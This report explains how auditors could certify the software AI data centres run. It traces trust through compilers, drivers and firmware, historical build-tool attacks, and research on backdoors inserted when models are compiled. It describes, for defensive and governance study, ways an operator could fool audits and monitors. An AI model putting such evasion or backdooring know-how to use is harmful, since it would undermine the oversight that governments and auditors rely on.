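# Trusting compilers, drivers and firmware when auditors certify the code an AI cluster runs

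## What an auditor certifies when approving a workload

Workload approval is a proposed way of governing AI in which a data centre may run only programs that an outside auditor has examined and put on a list. Under a typical rule, the data centre could serve a known AI model to its users but could not train a new one. Research papers call the data centre's operator the prover and the auditor the verifier. The auditor approves a workload, which is a program together with the model and settings it runs with.

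The auditor reads source code, which chips cannot run directly. Compilers, software libraries, drivers and firmware (software stored inside a device that starts and manages its hardware) turn that code into activity on thousands of chips. A flaw or deliberate change in any of these tools could make the chips do something nobody reviewed, so an approval is only as reliable as the auditor's grounds for trusting them.

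### Training and inference

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. The weights don't change during inference. The chips multiply a user's text through the weights layer by layer (a forward pass) to produce a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The program picks one of these words or pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

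Training changes the weights. The program runs the same forward pass on example data, measures the error *L*, and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it. Then it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the weights, ∇L(θ) is the slope of the error with respect to the weights, and η is the step size. Practical training programs refine this step, but they all write new values into θ, which inference doesn't require.

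Both activities consist mostly of matrix multiplication and run on the same chips, so an inspector cannot tell which one is happening in a building by counting its chips.

A government might still want to treat training and inference differently, because training produces more capable models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, build much of their analysis around limits on large training runs, because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for the risk from the resulting model. Inference produces no new model, and it is what customers pay for. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a self-described non-expert's survey, says that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off, and that verification tools would allow them to be switched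 back on.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two jobs an auditor might take on. Inference-only verification establishes that the monitored machines do nothing except inference from permitted models. Training verification checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a cap on total arithmetic operations. Lui thinks training verification is arguably harder but would let some training continue, and warns against relying entirely on inference-only verification. Inference and training also overlap in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own scored outputs, because producing those outputs is inference. A rule that permits inference must therefore also cover where the outputs may go.

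### From reviewed source to running machines

Suppose an operator wants to serve one approved model to the public. It gives the auditor the source code of a serving program, which receives prompts, queues them and passes them to the chips. The source includes GPU kernels, small programs that each do one job on an AI chip, such as a matrix multiplication. The operator also identifies the model's weights file by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

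After reading the code, the auditor certifies a claim about the source text, namely that with these weights and settings it answers prompts and does not train. The auditor has looked for a backward pass, any step that updates weights, and any way the program could accept new instructions from outside.

Next, the operator or the auditor builds the program. A toolchain (the compiler, assembler, linker, libraries and build scripts) translates the source into a binary, the machine code that chips can execute. At this step the auditor certifies source-binary correspondence, meaning that the binary does what the reviewed source specifies and nothing more. Reading the source carefully is no evidence of this. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert behaviour that appears in no source file.

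The binary then has to be loaded onto the machines. Firmware starts the hardware, drivers connect the operating system to the chips, and the binary and the weights go into memory. At this stage the auditor claims that these machines loaded that binary and those weights, and that nothing else on the machines could change what the binary and weights do. Evidence for this can come from attestation, a signed report from a device stating which software it has loaded. The report can be trusted only if the device that made it can be trusted and the key that signed it has stayed secret.

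The last claim is that the machines ran the approved program during the hours the operator declared, and that no other work shared the chips. The operator's logs are evidence of this only if the auditor trusts the software that writes them. The auditor can also get evidence from outside that software, by running a sample of the declared work again elsewhere (re-execution) or by using devices that record network traffic.

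The certificate depends on all of these claims together. An auditor who reads every line of source code correctly but assumes the build is faithful to it has certified only the source code. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for all the components whose failure or malicious behavior could make the certificate false.

### What reading source can settle

Even the first claim, the one about the text, cannot always be established, however diligent the auditor. No general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs or none have it. This is Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, and it applies to "never trains a model". Suppose a program searches the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture and starts training if it finds one. A checker that could always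 tell whether a program will train would settle that conjecture and every other conjecture of the same form. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules out such a checker.

The theorem is about arbitrary programs, which an auditor does not have to accept. The auditor can reject any program it cannot follow, although this will exclude some legitimate code. It can also restrict the language in which operators write approved programs, for example to computational graphs of bounded depth in StableHLO, a standard format for describing machine-learning operations. Such a graph has no open-ended loops and cannot contain an unbounded search through the whole numbers, so a checking program can examine every operation in it.

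The restriction makes auditors rely more on the toolchain. A short, high-level description of a model is easy to review because it leaves out how the chip will do the work, but the compiler then has to supply those details. The simpler the approved text, the larger the share of the final machine code that comes from tools rather than from anything the auditor read.

### Four things to verify

A workload certificate covers only part of what an agreement on AI would need. Baker, Kulp and colleagues' working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews, divides verification into four subgoals. It considers activity on the scale of thousands of AI chips running for several months.

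- **1A.** The operator produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims.
- **1B.** The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires, such as a particular result on a safety evaluation.
- **2A.** The operator's declarations account for the use of the known data centres.
- **2B.** Nobody has hidden data centres, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could serve for a violation.

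Toolchain trust affects 1A most directly. If the compiler adds something to the binary that is not in the source, the work did not happen as declared, even if the declaration looks honest.

It matters almost as much for 2A. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. If a cluster had *C* chip-hours available in a month and the declared jobs used *D*, the auditor wants *C* − *D* to be small. But this assumes that the chips did only the declared work during those *D* hours. If a binary does extra work within its declared time, *C* − *D* stays the same and the accounting doesn't reveal it.

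For 1B, the auditor can often choose its own tools by running the evaluation on machines it controls. It still has to know that the model under test is the one in service, which is a 1A question. Finding hidden data centres depends on chip supply records, satellite images and intelligence work, and hardly at all on compilers. The search might still miss some chips. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

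Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to meet these subgoals. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices outside them (network taps and analogue sensors such as power meters), and three depend on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence services). Code approval belongs mostly to the on-chip layer. For that layer, the paper lists verifying workload code "given verifiable system software" as an unsolved problem, so an auditor has to establish that the system software is verifiable before starting on the workload code.

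### Who proposes to approve code

Proposals from several groups include some form of code approval but differ in who reads what. Scher and Thiergart give inspectors a fairly modest role. They argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet, and that temporary access to an operator's code would give inspectors correctly labelled examples for learning what permitted work looks like from outside. For model evaluations, they go further and consider hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. They doubt that existing AI chips could protect such an arrangement from a well-resourced state.

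AI 2040 presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan centres on a list of approved programs. Chips move to licensed data centres where the other country's auditors may inspect. The operator may run only inference code and model weights from an agreed list, and checkers replay a sample of the traffic to see whether the listed code produced it. Lui notes that the plan puts inference-only verification first and verified training later. Software approval would depend on a good deal of ordinary regulation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan's duties include registration and inspection for chip factories, buyers and the data centres that host the chips.

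In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI), Cankaya gives the example of a rule that every AI system needs approval before deployment, including deployment inside the company that made it. The test might be passing a standard set of evaluations. Under such a rule, the auditor approves a model with its surrounding software, so the review covers what the system can do as well as its code.

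In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much an audit proves, rather than a list of programs. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level 1, recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and judge levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. A workload certificate that remained reliable even if the operator had tampered with its own compiler would belong near the top of this scale.

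### Domestic auditors and rival states

How much of the toolchain an auditor must doubt depends on who might be working against it, and two settings give very different answers.

In the domestic setting, an auditor checks a company under the law of the country where both operate. The chip vendor cooperates, so it can confirm which firmware is genuine and show the auditor source code in confidence. The operator is the only suspect. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes such a regime, in which companies report how they divide their computing power between research, safety work and customers, and third-party auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the computing they can see follows the declared split and that none is hidden from them, which is close to subgoals 1A and 2A. This is not easy even when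 the vendor cooperates. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that the baseline audit for such disclosures is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could keep the error to about 6%.

When one state audits a rival's cluster, the vendor may be on the operator's side. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the operator is "a colluding pact of a government and all its domestic companies" and the auditor is a similar pact that wants to steal the operator's secrets. On that assumption, a vendor's signature on firmware gives the other country very little assurance. Cankaya says each side should distrust, even after inspection, any information-processing chip that it did not make and assemble at home and any software that is neither formally verifiable nor its own.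 In an ordinary AI cluster, that includes nearly everything between the source code and the silicon.

Auditors from different countries would not be in the same position, because a handful of firms, such as NVIDIA in the United States and Huawei in China, design the chips. A Chinese auditor inspecting NVIDIA hardware in an American data centre would face a vendor and an operator that are both under the US government. If an American auditor inspected NVIDIA chips in China, the vendor would be from the auditor's own country, and the Chinese operator, rather than the auditor, would have reason to worry about what the firmware does.

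Cankaya argues that the auditor does not need perfect assurance. A state that has signed an agreement wants its cheating to stay secret, so it holds back when the chance of detection multiplied by the harm from exposure exceeds what it expects to gain. This deterrence helps only if the two sides can agree on what counts as detection. A hash mismatch might come from a violation, a software bug or a flipped bit in memory, and Cankaya wants both governments to agree in advance on how they would investigate one.

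### How far the pilots have come

All of these regimes are still proposals. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but this falls far short of allowing inspectors into each other's data centres.

The engineering has reached single-rack pilots and laboratory tests. Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification tools, wrote *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* in mid-2026. The paper describes the firm's own pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, and a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing. At Lucid, a government-funded team attacks verification mechanisms on H100 servers, controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes.

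Estimates of the time still needed vary. *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote parts of the plan, estimates that the monitoring technology will take one or two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, says data centres could be verified within a few years given serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, written by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), says only that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

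In a laboratory test, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current that a GPU drew and fitted a monitoring model to the permitted work alone. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training interleaved with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It needs no software on the operator's machines, but it must learn from a recording that contains only approved work. If the operator trains a model while the auditor makes that recording, the monitor can miss later training and give no sign that anything is wrong.

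## How build tools have altered programs without changing their source

People have doubted whether binaries match their source code for at least fifty years. In *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (1974), Karger and Schell reviewed the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. Multics let many people share one large computer, and the Air Force hoped to keep secret files on a machine that people without clearance would also use. The two officers concluded that a malicious user could break in with little effort.

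They also reasoned that a professional intruder would leave a trap door, a hidden way back in, in case staff found and fixed the original weakness. The best hiding place was the binary of a system program, because a change there does not appear in the printed source that staff read. But recompiling the program from source removes the change.

Karger and Schell saw that an intruder could get round this by putting the trap door in the compiler, which would then add it to the operating system at every recompilation. The Multics compiler for PL/I was itself written in PL/I, so the altered compiler could also preserve the alteration when staff recompiled it. Karger and Schell estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as the break-ins they had already carried out, and remarked that even several hundred times as much would be a nominal sum to a foreign agent.

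Karger and Schell tested whether a vendor would unknowingly ship an altered binary, though they did not build a compiler trap door. *Thirty Years Later* (2002) describes how they planted a harmless trap door in the Multics development system at MIT, and how Honeywell, the manufacturer, delivered it to a computer in the Pentagon. Nobody found it until about a year after their 1974 report came out, although the report contained a hint. It was discovered during a security audit at General Motors, when it returned an odd error.

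The Pentagon had tried to guard against this kind of tampering by contractually requiring Honeywell to hand over the source code so that the Pentagon could recompile the system. A workload auditor would ask roughly the same of an operator today, but a compiler trap door defeats this safeguard. The US government's later security standard therefore required vendors, for its highest class, to generate new versions from source with a compiler under strict configuration control.

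### Thompson's compiler

Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, reported in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), that he had made such a compiler work. He credited the idea to an Air Force document he could no longer identify. It was the Multics report, and Karger and Schell later gave him a new copy.

Programmers usually build each new version of a compiler with the previous one. An altered compiler binary can therefore add behaviour to the programs it compiles, including the next version of itself. The alteration then passes from one compiler binary to the next, while the source of the compiler and of every program stays clean. Rebuilding everything from that source with the altered compiler reproduces the alteration.

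Compilers inherit harmless details in the same way. The source of a C compiler can define the newline character in terms of itself, because the binary that compiles it already contains the number for a newline. That number appears nowhere in the source, but every new copy of the compiler has it.

Thompson's altered compiler produced a Unix login program that accepted a password of his choosing for any account. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. He added that he could equally have altered an assembler, a loader or processor microcode, and that such changes become harder to detect at each lower level. This matters for AI clusters because much of their software sits below anything an auditor would normally read.

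Thompson's program stayed private for decades. At a talk in March 2023, he mentioned that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked for it, so the software engineer Russ Cox asked. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) includes an annotated copy of the program and dates it to no later than June 1975. The program consists of 99 lines and a 20-line script. Cox ran it in a simulation of 1970s Unix, then wrote a modern equivalent for the Go compiler, where the added behaviour also survived a rebuild from clean source.

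From several slightly conflicting accounts, Cox concludes that Thompson induced another Unix group at Bell Labs to copy his compiler, and that the group's login program acquired the backdoor. A bug in Thompson's addition made the compiler grow a little each time it compiled itself, and members of the group noticed. They eventually broke the copying mechanism, apparently without Thompson's help, and ended up with a clean compiler. The version that Cox published doesn't have the bug, so an auditor cannot count on that kind of clue.

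Defenders have since developed a test called diverse double-compiling, which rebuilds a suspect compiler using an independent one and compares the results. Cox also points out that attackers hardly need Thompson's method because there are far easier ways to tamper with software. The best-known cases since then support this. Attackers have altered the files that come with a compiler, the server that runs the build, and the archive in which a project releases its source, and an auditor reading the source would have missed something different in each case.

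### Changes to the compiler's own files

In August 2009 the antivirus company Kaspersky (2009) reported a virus, Induc, that spread through Delphi, a programming environment for Windows. Practically every Delphi program includes a precompiled unit of standard text constants from Delphi's library. When an infected program ran on a machine with Delphi versions 4 to 7, the virus compiled an altered version of that unit, replaced the original with it, and deleted the altered source. From then on, every program the developer compiled on that machine carried the virus, although the developer's own code had not changed.

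The Induc virus did nothing except spread. Kaspersky ranked it among the 70 most common malicious programs the day after the company began detecting it, and guessed that there might be millions of copies, according to Securelist's *A short history of Induc*. Copies turned up in a popular media player, in the messaging program QIP and on CDs that magazines gave away. Some Brazilian criminals had infected their own banking malware by compiling it on infected machines. Sophos, another antivirus firm, received more than 3,000 different infected programs in about a day, according to Graham Cluley's *W32/Induc-A virus being spread by Delphi software houses*.

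A Russian programmer, Aleksandr Alekseev, identified Induc on 12 August 2009 and alerted antivirus companies. It had probably been circulating since before January 2009, the start date he estimated, because Kaspersky held infected files from late 2008.

Securelist reports that vendors had put many of the infected programs on allowlists, databases of software that security products treat as safe, because reputable companies had released them. It also reports that QIP checked a hash of its own program file whenever it started. QIP's makers had computed the hash after compiling, so the infected version passed the test and the disinfected version failed it. Similarly, a hash on a list of approved workloads would show that a machine has the listed binary, but not that the binary came only from the reviewed source.

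In 2015, malware called XcodeGhost spread through altered copies of Xcode, Apple's development tool. The official installer was nearly 3 GB and downloaded slowly in China, so some developers got copies from a Chinese file-sharing service instead. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* traced altered copies of versions 6.1 through 6.4 to that service. Someone had added a library file where Xcode looks for standard components, and the linker, which joins compiled pieces into one program, built the file's contents into the developers' apps.

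The affected apps sent information about the phone and the app to the attackers' servers. At least two passed Apple's App Store review before the discovery. Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack* reported that Apple emails released in its lawsuit with Epic Games put the total far higher, at more than 2,500 apps and 128 million users. Apple said it had no information that anyone had used the malware to do harm.

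Chinese iOS developers discovered the altered copies of Xcode and described them on the social network Weibo, and researchers at Alibaba published an analysis. By then, links to the installers had been on developer forums for about six months. Developers could have detected the changes by verifying Apple's signature on Xcode. When Palo Alto Networks did this with the altered copies, the result listed the extra files. The developers who downloaded them had evidently not checked the signature, or had not acted on the result.

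Both attacks altered a ready-made component that the toolchain adds to programs, not the part of the compiler that translates code. An auditor who carefully vetted the compiler itself but trusted its libraries would have missed them.

### Changes on the build server

Many large companies and US government agencies used Orion, network-monitoring software made by the American company SolarWinds. Attackers first entered SolarWinds' development environment on 4 September 2019, according to a company statement reported by Krebs on Security (2021), and soon began testing whether they could insert code into Orion.

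The attackers put a program on the server that built SolarWinds' Orion software. *SUNSPOT*, a technical analysis by CrowdStrike, one of the firms that investigated, explains that the program waited for an Orion build to begin, replaced one source file with an altered version, and restored the original when the build finished. The compiler correctly translated the altered file. A developer or auditor who opened the file before or after the build would have seen the original text. SolarWinds then signed and distributed the resulting update.

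SolarWinds estimates that nearly 18,000 of its customers received a compromised update, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. The attackers broke into far fewer of them. The Washington Times (2021) counted nine federal agencies and 100 companies. The Russian Foreign Intelligence Service carried out the attack, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), so the attack is also evidence of how much a state will invest in altering a build.

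FireEye, a security company and SolarWinds customer, detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, traced it to Orion and told SolarWinds. By then, more than fourteen months had passed since the first break-in. The chairman of the Senate intelligence committee complained that the government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity effort had failed to detect anything.

Much software is now built on rented servers that run scripts from many outside contributors, which gives attackers more ways to get in. In March 2025 somebody altered tj-actions/changed-files, a small add-on that more than 23,000 projects used in automated builds on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The altered add-on copied passwords and keys from the build machine's memory into the build's log, which anyone could read if the project was public. The security company StepSecurity noticed unexpected network traffic during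 builds and reported the attack. The attacker didn't change the finished programs, so this is a weaker parallel than SolarWinds. But the add-on had the access to do more, and most of the projects had never examined it.

### A change in the release archive

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that most versions of Linux include. Beginning in 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the project while other accounts, which investigators suspect were fake, pressed its maintainer to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained the authority to publish releases, and in February 2024 put a backdoor into version 5.6.0 that was also in version 5.6.1.

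Open-source projects keep their code in a public repository and also publish an archive of each release. Linux distributors often build from these archives, which should match the repository. In this case, the archives contained an altered build script that was not in the repository. During the build, the script extracted hidden code from compressed files that looked inert, but only on certain common kinds of Linux system. The resulting library could interfere with OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines, and would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on those machines.

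Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, found the backdoor in late March 2024 while investigating why remote logins on a test version of Debian Linux were slow and used too much processor time. A memory-checking tool was also reporting errors. The altered versions had reached development editions of several major distributions but few machines in everyday use. Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu, postponed a test release by a week and rebuilt all its packages because it couldn't rule out that the backdoor had affected others during compilation. In August 2025, the security company Binarly found that at least 35 ready-made Linux images on a public download site still contained the backdoor.

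"The source" could mean either the repository or the release archive, and only the archive contained the altered script. An auditor who reviewed the archive could have seen the script, but would have had to read the build scripts as closely as the program itself and ask why a compressed file was there. A reproducible build, which yields the same binary every time from the same source, would not have helped unless someone also compared the archive with the repository.

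Jia Tan also had the XZ project's permission to publish those files, whereas Induc, XcodeGhost and the SolarWinds attack all depended on outsiders who altered something without permission.

### What machine-learning compilers can change

Those cases involved ordinary software. AI models also go through a machine-learning compiler, which takes a model as a graph of mathematical operations and generates the GPU kernels that perform them.

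*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can add a backdoor to a model during compilation. Such a model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, and then gives an output the attacker chose. Earlier attacks generally put the backdoor into the weights during training, and defenders responded by inspecting the training data, the training procedure and the finished model. ImpNet's backdoor doesn't depend on the weights and doesn't exist until compilation, so inspecting the earlier stages cannot find it. Clifford and colleagues argue that some backdoors of this kind can be reliably detected only at the stage where the attacker inserts them.

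ImpNet weakens the part of the certificate that relies on a hash of the weights file. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the hash would match even though the served model would behave differently from the one the auditor tested.

ImpNet needs a compromised compiler, but *Your Compiler Is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an unmodified one can produce a similar result. Compilers rearrange arithmetic to make it faster, which can change the results very slightly, normally without anyone noticing. Chen and colleagues built models in which a trigger had no effect before compilation but worked as a backdoor afterwards. In tests on six models, three commercial compilers and two hardware platforms, the attack succeeded on every input that contained the trigger, kept the models' normal accuracy and escaped the leading detection tools.

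They then examined the 100 most popular models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without tampering with them. In 31, they found inputs that acted as natural triggers. So even when the compiler and operator are honest, an auditor can approve something slightly different from what runs. At least for safety evaluations, the auditor should therefore test the compiled model on the kind of hardware that will serve it.

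In both studies, the researchers made models give different answers to particular inputs. They did not make a machine train a model or hide that it was training one.

### Whether a toolchain has ever hidden a training run

As of December 2026, there is no public record of anyone demonstrating a toolchain that hides a training run. This is only weak evidence that it can't be done, because few researchers have had a reason to try and a government that had succeeded would be unlikely to announce it.

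Thompson's argument applies whatever behaviour the compiler adds, so a review of source code cannot by itself rule out training, just as it cannot rule out a secret password. The argument includes no estimate of how likely such a deception is, or of how long it would last once the machines were running.

Using altered build tools to hide a large training run would probably be harder to keep up than the attacks that have come to light, which added very little work to the machines they ran on. Securelist thought that Induc survived for months because it did nothing that antivirus tools could detect, and that any real function would have exposed it much sooner. Freund caught the XZ backdoor after noticing a small amount of extra processor time. The training that worries governments would occupy thousands of chips for months, drawing power and moving data throughout.

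In December 2024 attackers added undeclared computing to Ultralytics, an open-source library for image recognition, by tampering with its automated release process. Two published versions installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines, although the public source contained no such program. Users noticed within about a day. But mining is conspicuous, and these users could see what their own processors were doing. An auditor would have to get that information through the operator or from independent instruments, such as the current monitor that Kimpson tested.

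These discoveries offer only limited reassurance, because a list of known attacks contains only the ones that somebody found. Several of those finds involved luck. Thompson's colleagues found his attack because of a bug, and Freund was investigating a performance problem when he made his discovery.

The operator of an AI cluster would also start from a stronger position than most of these attackers. CrowdStrike noted that the people who altered Orion took great care not to break a build, because a failure would have led SolarWinds' developers to investigate. An operator trying to deceive an auditor would own the build server and employ the developers.

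## What software and firmware an AI cluster asks an auditor to trust

An operator writes only a small part of the code its cluster runs. The serving program sits on top of a dozen or so layers from chip vendors, open-source projects and component makers, and the auditor's certificate depends on nearly all of them.

A user's prompt arrives at the serving program, for example the open-source vLLM, which groups prompts into batches. The serving program calls a framework, usually PyTorch or JAX, which represents the model as a series of operations on large arrays of numbers. A graph compiler such as XLA examines the whole series and merges operations so that the chips move less data. For each operation, the software either takes a ready-made GPU kernel from the chip vendor's libraries or generates a new one, often with Triton, a language and compiler for writing GPU kernels. The vendor's final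 compiler turns new kernels into chip instructions, and the driver loads them. (An operating system also has a core part called the kernel, which has nothing to do with GPU kernels.)

The table lists the layers in an NVIDIA server running Linux, with their rough sizes. The sizes for the BIOS, which starts the server, and the management controller come from update files that NVIDIA lists for a GB200 switch tray, which connects GPUs and contains the same kinds of controller as a server.

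| Layer | Role | Is the source public? | Rough size | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving program (vLLM or in-house) | Batches prompts and schedules work | vLLM yes; in-house programs usually no | Hundreds of thousands of lines | Usually nobody; projects publish hashes |
| Framework (PyTorch, JAX) | Runs the model's operations | Yes | Over a million lines for PyTorch | Usually nobody; projects publish hashes |
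| Graph and kernel compilers (XLA, Triton) | Merge operations and generate GPU kernels | Yes | Hundreds of thousands of lines or more | Usually nobody; projects publish hashes |
| Vendor libraries (cuBLAS, cuDNN, NCCL) | Supply ready-made kernels and communication between chips | NCCL yes; cuBLAS and cuDNN no | Hundreds of megabytes | NVIDIA, for its Linux packages |
| Final compiler (ptxas) | Produces chip instructions | No | Tens of megabytes | NVIDIA, for its Linux packages |
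| GPU driver, application side | Loads programs and can compile them | No | Tens of megabytes or more | NVIDIA, for its Linux packages |
| GPU driver, operating-system side | Controls the GPU and its memory | Yes, since 2022 | Hundreds of thousands of lines | Whoever builds it, often the Linux distributor |
| Operating system and hypervisor | Share out the machine and keep programs apart | Yes | Tens of millions of lines for Linux | The Linux distributor |
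| GPU firmware | Starts and manages the chip | No | Tens of megabytes | NVIDIA |
| BIOS | Starts the server | Mostly no | 17 MB | The server's maker |
| Management controller | Handles remote power control, sensors and updates | Sometimes in part | 65 MB | The server's maker |
| Network card | Moves data between servers | No | Tens of megabytes | The card's maker |

A signature identifies who released a file but doesn't show what the file does. Public source code also has limits. The auditor still has to confirm that the binary on the machine was built from it, and a project like PyTorch has too much code for anyone to read in full for one certificate.

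PyTorch also contains everything needed for training, so an auditor who searches the whole software stack for a backward pass will find one. The auditor can more usefully check that the serving program never calls it. Alternatively, the auditor could ask the operator to use a smaller framework without training functions, which would also leave less code to read.

### NVIDIA's path from source to chip

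Programs for NVIDIA chips use CUDA, the company's programming platform. A CUDA source file mixes code for the server's ordinary processor with code for the GPU, and a tool called nvcc separates them. A C++ compiler, which can be open-source, such as GCC, translates the processor code. The GPU code goes through what NVIDIA (2026) calls "the proprietary NVIDIA compilers and assembler".

nvcc compiles the GPU code in two stages. The first produces PTX, a human-readable intermediate language that NVIDIA documents publicly. In the second, a program called ptxas translates PTX into a cubin, a file of instructions for a particular kind of GPU. nvcc then packs the results into the finished program and adds NVIDIA's runtime library, which is also closed-source.

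NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* gives the example of a kernel that adds two lists of numbers. Its PTX version has 22 instructions, only one of which adds the numbers. The others work out which pair of numbers to handle, check that the pair lies within the lists, and move data to and from memory. A patient reviewer could compare the PTX with the C++ line by line. Open tools can also perform the first stage, including the LLVM compiler project, which Triton uses to produce PTX.

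The second stage is harder to check. PTX describes an imaginary GPU, so ptxas has to do a good deal of work to fit the code to a real one. NVIDIA says ptxas behaves more like a compiler than a traditional assembler, and its source is closed. NVIDIA also changes the real instruction set between generations, and code built for its Hopper chips will not run on their successor, Blackwell. NVIDIA provides a tool that displays a cubin as readable instructions, but it has not published a complete specification of how the chip encodes them. An auditor checking ptxas's output therefore has to rely on either NVIDIA's own tool or outside researchers who have worked out parts of the encoding.

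Since version 13.3, CUDA's C++ compiler, nvcc, has accepted "tile" code as well as code compiled through PTX. Tile code describes work on blocks of data and has its own intermediate language, cuda_tile. A program can contain both kinds. NVIDIA warns that nvcc's internal steps may change with any release and tells developers not to copy them into build scripts. Auditors who approve "the CUDA compiler" would therefore have to name an exact version.

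### The open driver modules and their closed firmware

In May 2022, NVIDIA released the source of its Linux kernel modules, the parts of the driver that run inside the operating system. The first release was mainly for data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA says Blackwell and later chips work only with the open modules. It publishes the modules' source with every driver release and also supplies precompiled copies, but an operator or auditor can build the modules from source instead.

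The application side of the driver, which includes a compiler for PTX, remains closed and is the same whichever kernel modules the operator installs. In the forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, a reply on NVIDIA's behalf recommends using the open modules with the proprietary application side in production.

The open modules also need closed firmware. NVIDIA GPUs since the Turing generation of 2018 have contained a GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor that starts and manages the rest of the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*, the GSP takes over tasks that the driver traditionally performed on the server's main processor. The modules must run with GSP firmware and application-side files from the same driver release, according to NVIDIA's instructions, which are reproduced in a Debian package update.

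According to the personal site threedots.ovh, the driver's core module is 44 MB in the closed version and 6.3 MB in the open one. The closed file also contains some firmware, so the difference does not measure how much work has moved to the GSP. Still, the firmware is large. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reported on the files NVIDIA contributed to Linux's firmware collection, which include the GSP's share of the driver. An auditor who has read the open modules has read only the part of the driver that runs on the main processor.

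Replacing NVIDIA's driver wouldn't remove the dependency on NVIDIA's firmware. The independent Nouveau driver can load the same firmware, and Nova, a newer Linux driver that NVIDIA engineers are helping to write, also loads it.

The GSP is one of several small processors inside the GPU. The Linux kernel document *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, which covers Ampere and earlier chips, also lists a security engine and a power-management unit. On these chips, secure boot begins with code fixed in the chip, which checks the signature on the first firmware. That firmware then checks the rest. Hopper and Blackwell instead start through a Foundation Security Processor, according to a June 2026 entry in the Linux change log *linux-rng/Documentation/gpu/nova, branch master* (2026). Auditors therefore need to recheck an inventory made for one GPU generation before using it for the next.

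### Firmware in the rest of the server

A server contains far more firmware than its GPUs do. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.05.1*, which covers one of the company's own AI servers, lists separate firmware versions for the management controller, the BIOS, the security chips that check both, several small logic chips, a Broadcom switch, NVIDIA and Intel network cards, solid-state drives from more than one maker, and the power supplies. The GPU tray has its own management controller and security chip. The guide for the older B200 also lists retimers from Astera Labs, which clean up signals between components.

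Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that each AI accelerator contains components from several manufacturers. NVIDIA could not give an auditor the source code for all of the firmware on these components even if it wanted to.

Some of these parts need more attention than others. A power supply's firmware cannot read the server's memory, but a fast network card can read and write it without going through the main processor. NVIDIA's BlueField cards also run their own operating system. A management controller can restart the server and install firmware. The inventory should therefore record each component's name and what it can access or control.

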